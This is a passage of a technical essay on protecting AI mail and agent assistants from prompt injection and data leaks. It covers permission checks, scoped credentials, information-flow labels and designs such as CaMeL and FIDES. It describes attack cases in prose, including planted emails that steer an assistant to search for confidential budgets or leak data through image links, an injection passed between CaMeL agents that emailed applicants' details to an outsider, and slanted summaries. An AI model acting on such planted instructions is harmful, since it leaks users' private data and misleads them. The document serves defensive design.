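| Rights for one task | 12 | No |

### Files that too many people can open

The user's full rights are often wider than anyone intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but many employees can view a lot because of sites open to the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.

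Overshared files used to be safe mostly because they were tedious to find. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of sensitive HR documents on a site open to all staff. The documents might go unnoticed if people had to navigate to the site themselves, but Copilot brings them up as soon as someone asks a matching question.

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 41% said their organisation left SharePoint sites open to all staff, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying an AI tool. While 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, just 4% could produce a complete access report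 within an hour.

Syskit, which ran the survey, sells software for managing these permissions, so it benefits from alarming figures. But Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks in adopting Copilot, and respondents have more reason to hide lax settings than to invent them.

Sharing files too widely makes prompt injection worse because it gives an attacker more assistants through which to reach them. Suppose an attack on any one employee's assistant has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. If ten people can open the salary file, the chance that the attacker steers at least one assistant with access to it is about 1%. If all 500 employees can open it, the chance is 39%.

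Companies can also label files as confidential and configure the assistant to ignore them, but this works only if the software enforces the restriction correctly. John reports that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to block this. Microsoft says it has addressed the error.

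### Checking access before, during or after the search

A retrieval system can check a user's access rights at several points. It can exclude forbidden documents before ranking, drop them after ranking but before the results reach the model, or let the model read everything the search returns and then remove forbidden material from the answer.

Checking the answer, the last of these, happens too late. The model has already read the forbidden text, which may have affected every sentence. If the component has a web tool, the data may already have left in a request, as it did in ShadowLeak. The filter also has to recognise a fact however it is worded. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a filter that deleted any part of an answer matching a short sequence from a protected document. It stopped verbatim copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could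 ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a small model, Qwen3-8B.

Filtering passages after they are ranked but before the model reads them keeps forbidden text away from the model, provided the filter works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest method to build and the weakest, since no other safeguard keeps forbidden passages from the model if the filter fails. The method can also discard useful results. If the software takes the top 20 passages and 15 are forbidden, the model gets five, even when the 21st was relevant and permitted.

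There is a subtler problem with searching everything first, which has nothing to do with language models. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked databases that find all the matches for a query and then remove those the user may not see. With *Q* the query, *T* the whole table and *P* the access policy, the response time is roughly

time(*Q* on *T*) + time(*P* on the matches).

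If the query matches nothing, the second term is close to zero. If it matches a hidden row, the database spends a little time rejecting that row, and the user can measure the delay. A user can therefore test whether any hidden salary lies in a certain range, halve the range and test again. Finding one value among a million takes about 20 such queries. Espiritu and Cash reconstructed whole rows this way in the PostgreSQL database. They also exploited ranking scores in the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which depended partly on hidden documents. These attacks need many precise queries, so they are more practical for a colleague who can run searches than for a stranger who can only send an email.

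Checking permissions before ranking avoids most of these problems. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested this on a personal assistant that remembers conversations with different groups of people. The software labels each memory with the people who were present and adds it to the context only if everyone in the current conversation was among them. In 10,000 simulated histories, unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of contexts, and the restricted versions put them into none. With the restriction, the share of relevant, permitted items that appeared among the first five results also rose by 0.30, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

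Liu's experiment doesn't show that the earlier check is necessary to protect the model, because a version that filtered after ranking also kept the forbidden items out of the context. The lost results and the timing leaks are stronger reasons to check earlier. However, *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) finds that filtering afterwards is more efficient when the user is allowed to see most of the data. A company can also use both checks and put its most sensitive documents in a separate store, as in the main example of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

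None of this protects the mail assistant from the stranger, because the employee is allowed to read all 40,000 messages, including the planted one, and even a perfect access filter would let them all through.

### Twelve references in place of a mailbox

Under the object-capability rules, a program can use only the references it holds. The mail assistant would therefore receive only the twelve messages needed to answer the question and have no way to name any others.

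1. The employee asks what suppliers have written about renewing their contracts.
2. An ordinary search program looks through the mailbox and finds the twelve best matches.
3. It stores references to those messages in a list and gives the assistant a tool that opens items from the list.
4. The assistant reads them and answers, and the software discards the list.

A language model produces only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference. The tool holds the references, and the model requests a message by its number, from 1 to 12. If planted text causes the model to request number 13, or "the finance director's last email", the tool has no reference to use. Similarly, the user's shell can open a file and pass it to the Unix command `cat`, so `cat` doesn't need to open files itself.

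Suppose the stranger's email is one of the twelve, and it contains an instruction to look for confidential budgets and put any findings into the answer. A model with standing access can search the mailbox and the shared drive, and every access check passes. Giving the model only the twelve references may not make it any less likely to follow the instruction, but it prevents the search and limits the private text the model can use to the other eleven messages.

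| | Standing access | Twelve references |
|---|---|---|
| Other messages within reach | 39,999 | 11 |
| Files on the shared drive | All that the employee can open | None |
| New reads after the answer | Still possible | Impossible |

The number of exposed messages falls by a factor of about 3,600, but it can grow over time because the stranger's email may match other questions. If the employee asks 100 questions in a week and the email gets into the results for five of them, it can expose at most 5 × 11 = 55 other messages. With standing access, one successful injection can expose all 39,999.

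Counting messages makes the design look slightly safer than it is. The eleven that remain contain the other suppliers' terms, which may be the only messages worth stealing if the stranger is a rival supplier. The assistant also reads all twelve together, so the planted email can still distort its account of the others.

### Narrowing, expiry and revocation

The software can give the assistant a reference to a stand-in that returns only part of a message, much as Miller's caretaker stands between one object and another. To answer "Which suppliers wrote to me this month?", the assistant needs only senders, dates and perhaps subject lines. Leaving out the bodies protects their private text and keeps out any instructions an attacker hid in them. The attacker is then limited to the subject line, which has little room for a convincing request.

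The software can also remove one-time login codes, which are short, valuable and not needed to answer a question about contracts. It has to check subject lines as well as bodies, since SearchLeak could steal a security code from the subject line alone. Simple pattern matching will miss some codes and delete some order numbers by mistake.

For databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes separate checks on the person or company in the query, the business area, and the individual fields. An HR assistant might then be able to look up a colleague's office and start date but never receive their salary. The checks run outside the language model, before the query is executed.

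References should expire as well. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming assistant that connects to GitHub with an old, broad type of access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can access. A narrower token would be safe for this task but too weak for the next one, which might be to fix some code. Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents hold very little access by default and borrow more on short leases, at a price that rises with the power of what they borrow. The agent can see the price and give access back early. They report no measurements and leave open how well the design would work.

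An organisation also has to decide when the software checks access rights, because an employee might lose the right to a file while the assistant is still working on a long report. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that the organisation should choose deliberately between checking when the task starts, at each access, and when the task ends. Checking at each access is the safest for reading, because the assistant then can't open a file after the employee has lost the right to it.

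Revocation can't undo a read, so Parkinson and colleagues treat a session as containing private data until the software discards the context, even if the lease ended long before. For the mail assistant, the sensible rule is to discard the context along with the twelve references. Otherwise, a planted email that the assistant reads while answering the employee's next question could still reach the messages it read for the previous question. Anything the assistant has saved to long-term memory would remain even after the context is discarded.

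### Who chooses the twelve

The main objection to this design is that search is useful because it is broad. The employee asks the assistant because they don't know which of the 40,000 messages matter. Whatever chooses the twelve messages seems to need the access that the design takes away.

The component that searches the mailbox needs access to every message, but it doesn't have to be a language model that follows instructions. A search program can score messages without acting on instructions in them. In simple vector search, a message's score depends only on that message and the question. A planted email can raise its own score, and may push a genuine supplier out of the top twelve, but it can't make the search return an unrelated budget. The danger returns if the model reads the planted email and then writes new search queries, as many assistants now do.

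The choice is therefore safest if the software makes it from the user's request before the model reads any untrusted text. *MasDrift* (2026) applies this to teams of agents. A separate agent turns the user's original request into a rule for each tool, and as the agents delegate work to each other, they can narrow the rules but never widen them. Text that an agent reads later can't affect existing rules. The method is weaker if the request contains a stranger's words, for example because the user pasted in an email or followed a link with a ready-made question.

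Limiting the assistant to the twelve listed messages also makes it less capable. One of them might refer to "the terms I sent in March", and the assistant can't open the March message if it isn't on the list. A request such as "Is there anything urgent I've missed?" doesn't identify which messages to list. The software could offer subject lines from the past week, but the employee may have meant something else.

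Asking the user solves the problem of the March message. The software can show the message's sender, date and subject, taken from the mail system, and open it if the employee agrees. People already do something similar when they pick a file in a program's "Open" window, where one click both names the file and grants access to it. Asking about every message would be much less sensible. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those approvals may have been correct, but a person who nearly always clicks yes has probably stopped reading the requests carefully.

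A separate selector could choose the permissions instead. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task required. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and used an agent with all 15 as the baseline. Fixed limits for each department reduced the weighted total by 27.9%, and adding the selector increased the reduction to 84.4%.

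Part of that reduction was a mistake, because the selector withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, above the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. Permissions to read databases, email and an internal wiki made up 58% of the excess grants. The 600 tasks came from an imaginary company, and Noyan acknowledges that the selector will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the task description. Its choices are also far too coarse for the mail assistant, since a permission to read email covers all 40,000 messages.

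*Privacy Conductor* (2026) avoids the tampering problem with a gate that never reads the request and applies rules about roles and relationships. Persuasive wording can't affect this gate, but the gate also can't tailor access to the question. Developers could instead train the main agent to give its helpers less access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a land-boundary dispute in which the main agent split satellite images, survey data and legal text among three helpers. The trained model gave them narrower access than the untrained one, and the task still succeeded. That is a single case, and a main agent that had already read planted text would be a poor judge of what its helpers should see.

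For the mail assistant, the best combination is probably an ordinary search based on the employee's own words and a request for approval before the model reads anything outside the results. A trained selector would be more useful earlier, to decide whether to search the mailbox, the shared drive or both.

### Choosing tools and choosing objects

Common software for building agents supports a much cruder version of least privilege. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to payment services. All three let a developer choose which tools a model can call, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were authorised before running it.

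(The title uses "capability gate" for a limit on which tools are available. This has little to do with a capability in the older sense of an unforgeable reference to one object.)

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that called a tool to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The tool was on the permitted list and the account number was in the right format, so LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system. A companion test did the same with LlamaIndex. The developers of these products leave further checks to whoever builds the agent, who can add them, so this is a risky default more than a bug. Stripe's servers may also apply checks that the public code doesn't show.

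Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks every call against rules a person wrote in advance and refuses any call they don't cover. In the tests it stopped all 48 prepared attacks, along with 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted its attempts over 40 rounds. It let through all ten legitimate calls in the main control test. These are small tests by the tool's own author. One of them exposed a hole in an early version, which had accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number".

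The audit was about payments, but the same gap affects reading. Suppose the mail assistant has a tool that opens a message by its number in the mailbox. A rule about tools can allow the assistant to open messages, but a rule about objects is needed to stop it from opening message 17,204, which isn't one of the twelve. Without the second rule, whoever steers the model can read the whole mailbox, even if every other tool is removed.

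### Measuring credentials for one task

One way to apply the rule about objects is to give the agent a credential listing the actions and objects its task requires. The mail server then checks each request against the list. Hagverdiyev (2026) measured the effect of this in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, using five small open models and 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments.

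Hagverdiyev recorded the requests models made after reading planted text, then submitted each request unchanged with a broad credential and with three kinds of narrow one. Reusing the same requests avoids the random variation in models' behaviour that might partly account for the result of a simple before-and-after comparison. With the broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action, while none did with any of the narrow credentials. Of the 2,054 requests the models made outside their tasks, 1,649 succeeded with the broad credential and the rest failed for reasons other than the credential.

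Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions for each scenario and counted as harmful only requests that fell outside it and succeeded, so any server that enforced the list correctly would also have scored zero. The server never refused a permitted request, which shows that narrow credentials needn't block legitimate work. After a refusal, the models usually went on to a safe next step, although the weakest did so only about 54% of the time. Nobody checked whether their final answers were right. In a small additional test with AgentDojo, narrow credentials cut successful attacks from 11 in 24 runs to none, but the models finished the user's task in only five or six of the 24 runs with either narrow or broad credentials.

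The measure also treats everything on the list as harmless. If the stranger's email makes the mail assistant misquote a rival's price, or put that price into the address of an image, the assistant has still opened only the messages it was supposed to open, so the mail server has no improper request to refuse.

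## Separating untrusted text from private data and labelling what flows

A misquoted price or an image that leaks data does harm after the mail server has finished its checks, so other software has to keep checking once the assistant has read the messages. Information-flow control does this by labelling each piece of data with how secret and how trustworthy it is. Anything made from the data inherits its labels, and the software checks them against a rule before the result goes anywhere.

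### Secrecy and trust labels

The mathematics goes back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which arranged a system's security classes in a lattice. A lattice is a set of labels ordered by strictness, written ⊑. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

Trust needs only two labels, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Their join is untrusted, the same rule that applied to the expense agent's digest.

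Secrecy could also have two labels, public and secret, but a list of permitted readers is more useful. If *A*, *B* and *C* may read one document and *B*, *C* and *D* may read another, only people on both lists may read something based on both:

{*A*, *B*, *C*} ⊔ {*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*} \ {*A*} = {*A*, *B*, *C*} ∩ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}.

 Here {*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*} \ {*A*} means all four people except *A*, which is the second document's list of readers.

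Suppose the mail assistant reads a private contract, which the employee and the company's lawyer may see, and then a stranger's email.

| | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private contract | Employee, lawyer | Trusted |
| Stranger's email | Employee, stranger | Untrusted |
| Any answer based on both | Employee | Untrusted |

The lawyer loses access to the answer even if every word of it comes from the contract. Software can't reliably tell which passages in the context shaped a model's output, so the safe course is to give the output the join of the labels on everything in the context.

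Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, check these labels with two basic rules. The secrecy rule lets data leave only if

recipients ⊆ permitted readers.

The trust rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data.

The assistant may show its answer to the employee, who is on the list of readers. If the answer links to an image on the stranger's server, the secrecy rule blocks the request for that image, because the stranger isn't on the list. The rule works even if the stranger's email has completely fooled the model, and the software doesn't have to recognise the attack.

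A rule protects only the places where a developer applies it. Costa and colleagues normally check tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. The mail assistant has no sending tool, so checking only tool calls would miss an image in its reply. The developer has to treat every image and link as a message to whoever runs the server it points to. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* likewise suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels.

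### One model plans and another reads

Once a stranger's email enters a model's context, everything the model then writes is untrusted. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

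If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the pattern works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

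An instruction in the email can change the summary, but it can't start a search for confidential budgets, because the model that chooses the searches never reads the email. The main benefit for the mail assistant is that the stranger no longer controls what the assistant opens next.

The quarantined model may still read the stranger's email alongside eleven private ones, and could put the private emails' contents into an image address. Willison therefore also bans images and links outside an approved list. Even then, the summary could persuade the user to copy scrambled data into a stranger's website. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it complicates the software and one programming mistake can let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

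Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

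### CaMeL: a request becomes a program

DeepMind proposed CaMeL as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the language Python, that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
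2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It records where the email came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model extracts the address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address, and marks it as derived from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that the recipient must be trusted. It sends the reminder to a known address and asks the user about an unknown one.

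Planted text can change the address but can't add a step to the program. The changed address also triggers a question to the user, who still has to notice that it isn't Bob's.

DeepMind calls the records attached to each value "capabilities", and the system's name, CaMeL, is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". These records describe data and travel with it, unlike the references in an object-capability system.

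DeepMind says CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type, including CaMeL, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

CaMeL was also designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent could only read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. It passed the text to a coordinating agent, which included a summary in its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's words and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

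The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The gap between the last two rows is small, so the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited the weakness. The researchers had also switched off CaMeL's policies to test the separation alone. A rule about recipients might have stopped the email to the outsider if the labels had reached the third agent. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

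### FIDES: labels in the agent loop

CaMeL's planning model fixes its program before it reads any data. This works for a request to forward a report, but not for a request to do whatever is on today's to-do list. Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets the planner choose its steps as it goes.

After each tool call, FIDES compares the result's labels with the label on the planner's context. It shows the planner any part that wouldn't make the context's label stricter and hides the rest behind variables. For example, the planner might see a trusted timestamp but only a variable name in place of an email's body. The planner can pass that variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents, or open it to read the contents itself. Opening it makes the context untrusted, and the trust rule then blocks consequential actions.

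Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The table shows the share that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed when it was not under attack.

| Tasks | No defence | Rules, but nothing hidden | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 44% | 61% |

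Hiding untrusted text restores much of the task completion lost to the rules, but FIDES's completion rate is still 23 percentage points below that of an agent with no defence. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which seems to understate it. However, many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trust rule forbids.

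In the attack tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its rules switched off and none with them on. FIDES blocked them all partly because the researchers had marked as untrusted every type of field that AgentDojo attacks use. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it may miss a source. If its labels are right, more persuasive wording doesn't help an attack succeed, because the rules don't depend on the wording.

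The proof behind FIDES also does not cover indirect leaks. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer private data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this omission as a deliberate relaxation. Blocking every such leak would rule out nearly all outside calls after the agent had read anything private.

### Simpler designs

A company with one narrow task may not need a new interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some flexibility for protection. In all six, once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

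| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change the text that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Cause a wrong value for its own document |
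| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Change the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model answers | Steer the answer, if it arrives in retrieved data |

The action selector doesn't work for the mail assistant, which has to read messages to answer. Map-reduce suits it better. In the paper's example, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, and another model then writes and sends the email. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounts, but the file can't make the agent collect other files.

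That holds only if the model that writes the email doesn't read the invoices. If it does, the planted text could still steer it. Ordinary software can attach the files without showing the model their contents.

### What a yes/no answer gains

An invoice check works because "yes" has no room for an instruction. FIDES builds this into its labels by ranking types of output according to how much they can carry:

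yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text.

The software enforces the output type by letting the quarantined model generate only tokens that fit it. A policy can then let the planner act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted prose. For example, to decide whether to add a meeting to a calendar, the planner only needs to know whether an email asks for one.

The mail assistant could have a model read each supplier's email separately and return three values: whether the email offers a renewal, the price as a number, and the expiry date. Another model could safely turn those values into a readable summary, because none of them can carry a planted instruction. The summary would leave out any condition that doesn't fit the three fields, such as a discount for paying early.

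A wrong value can still do harm. A supplier's email could produce a false price for that supplier, and an intruder's log entry could produce a false "benign" classification. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. A quarantined model reads the reviews and returns "true", and the agent books the hotel. If a planted review produced a false "true", the agent would spend the user's money, even though the attacker controlled only one bit.

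The limit applies to each answer separately, so twenty yes/no answers are enough to reveal a six-digit security code. If the answers can reach an outsider, the developer also has to limit the number of questions.

There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Costa and colleagues left the enforced output types out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

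### False answers with correct labels

Labels record where data came from and who may see it, but not whether it is true. If the stranger's email makes the assistant leave out the cheapest supplier, the answer still passes the secrecy rule because it goes only to the employee. The trust rule doesn't apply because showing an answer isn't a consequential action.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver as usual. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent tell the user that a place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". AgentDojo counts this as a success for the attacker. The researchers removed such cases from their totals because the text changed no action and leaked no data, so their score of zero successful attacks does not measure misreporting.

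Siu and colleagues treat controlling data flows as one of four conditions for security. The others concern whose instructions an agent follows, whether its goal is the user's, and whether each action serves that goal. A defence that enforces only some of these conditions will miss attacks that violate the others, such as one that slants a summary.

A stricter policy could prohibit displaying untrusted text, but then the mail assistant couldn't report what suppliers had written. Costa and colleagues suggest showing the label to the user instead. Users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every answer. Labelling each line with its source is much more informative, and is possible if the assistant reads each email separately.

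Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) advises developers against using FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools and "the worst case is a wrong answer". That is reasonable for false answers, which FIDES wouldn't prevent. But a developer could easily put the mail assistant in this group and forget that its answers can leak data. The same advice recommends FIDES for agents that read email or handle data of mixed sensitivity, and the mail assistant does both.

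### Label spread and approved exceptions

Labels only get stricter as data accumulates. Suppose the assistant summarises twelve emails, each from a different supplier and readable only by that supplier and the employee. Only the employee can read all twelve, so only the employee can receive the summary. Even if the employee's manager had received copies of eleven of the emails, the rule would stop the assistant from sending the manager the summary.

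Sometimes this is the right result. In an example from Microsoft, an agent answers a user's email after reading one message from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't entitled to see those figures. Only the user is on both messages' reader lists, so the agent can't reply to Marco without approval. The rule prevents a leak even though no attacker is involved.

The untrusted label spreads even faster, because almost any question about a mailbox brings in an outsider's message, and everything based on that message is also untrusted. An agent that can take consequential actions then needs someone to approve exceptions. The user can approve a single action or endorse a piece of data, which means relabelling it as trusted. Relabelling private data so that more people can see it is called declassification.

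Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and rules so it can avoid unnecessary violations. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse data as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But any instruction planted in the email also becomes trusted, and the user may not see it if the attacker has hidden it in white text. Prudentia doesn't offer a general way to declassify private data, because whether the data may be released depends on the situation.

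The researchers argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to these defences. An undefended agent completes more tasks partly because the tests let it act without asking, whereas many real products request approval for every consequential action. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, they counted the tasks each agent completed without needing any approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
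|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across its completed tasks and FIDES about 37, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These figures assume that a person always recognises an attack when asked, but most of Anthropic's paid testers missed the dangerous command. People may pay more attention if the software asks less often, but this study didn't test that.

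*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a shell, the program through which agents run text commands. A log analyst might use one to search thousands of files. Flowsh tracks which files a command opens, so files it leaves unopened don't affect the labels. It also stores labels with any file the command saves, so a summary of a stranger's email is still labelled untrusted a week later. Flowsh can hold back changes to files until the user approves them. It can't undo a web request, so it checks each one before sending it.

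Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection.

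Someone also has to write the policies and label the data. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any design that leaves this to users. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely.

### Early products

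In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the framework treats them as trusted and public, which is the least safe choice. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled results should count as untrusted instead. At least for tools that read mail or web pages, they should, because a forgotten label would then cause an unnecessary approval request rather than a leak.

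Microsoft and GitHub have also added optional labels to the server that connects agents to GitHub. The server marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. A rule can then stop an agent from posting publicly once it has read both kinds, which would prevent leaks like GitLost. The labels are crude, since a private repository may contain untrusted text, such as a bug report pasted in from a customer. GitHub's command-line assistant can enforce rules based on these labels, but the feature is experimental and covers only some tools.

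For tools without labels, Microsoft suggests using the Model Context Protocol's existing hints. An agent could always run a read-only tool that doesn't reach outside systems. If a read-only tool does reach outside systems, the agent could run it only when everything in the request is public. If the mail assistant could open web pages, this rule would let it visit a supplier's public price list but not a web address containing a price from a confidential contract.
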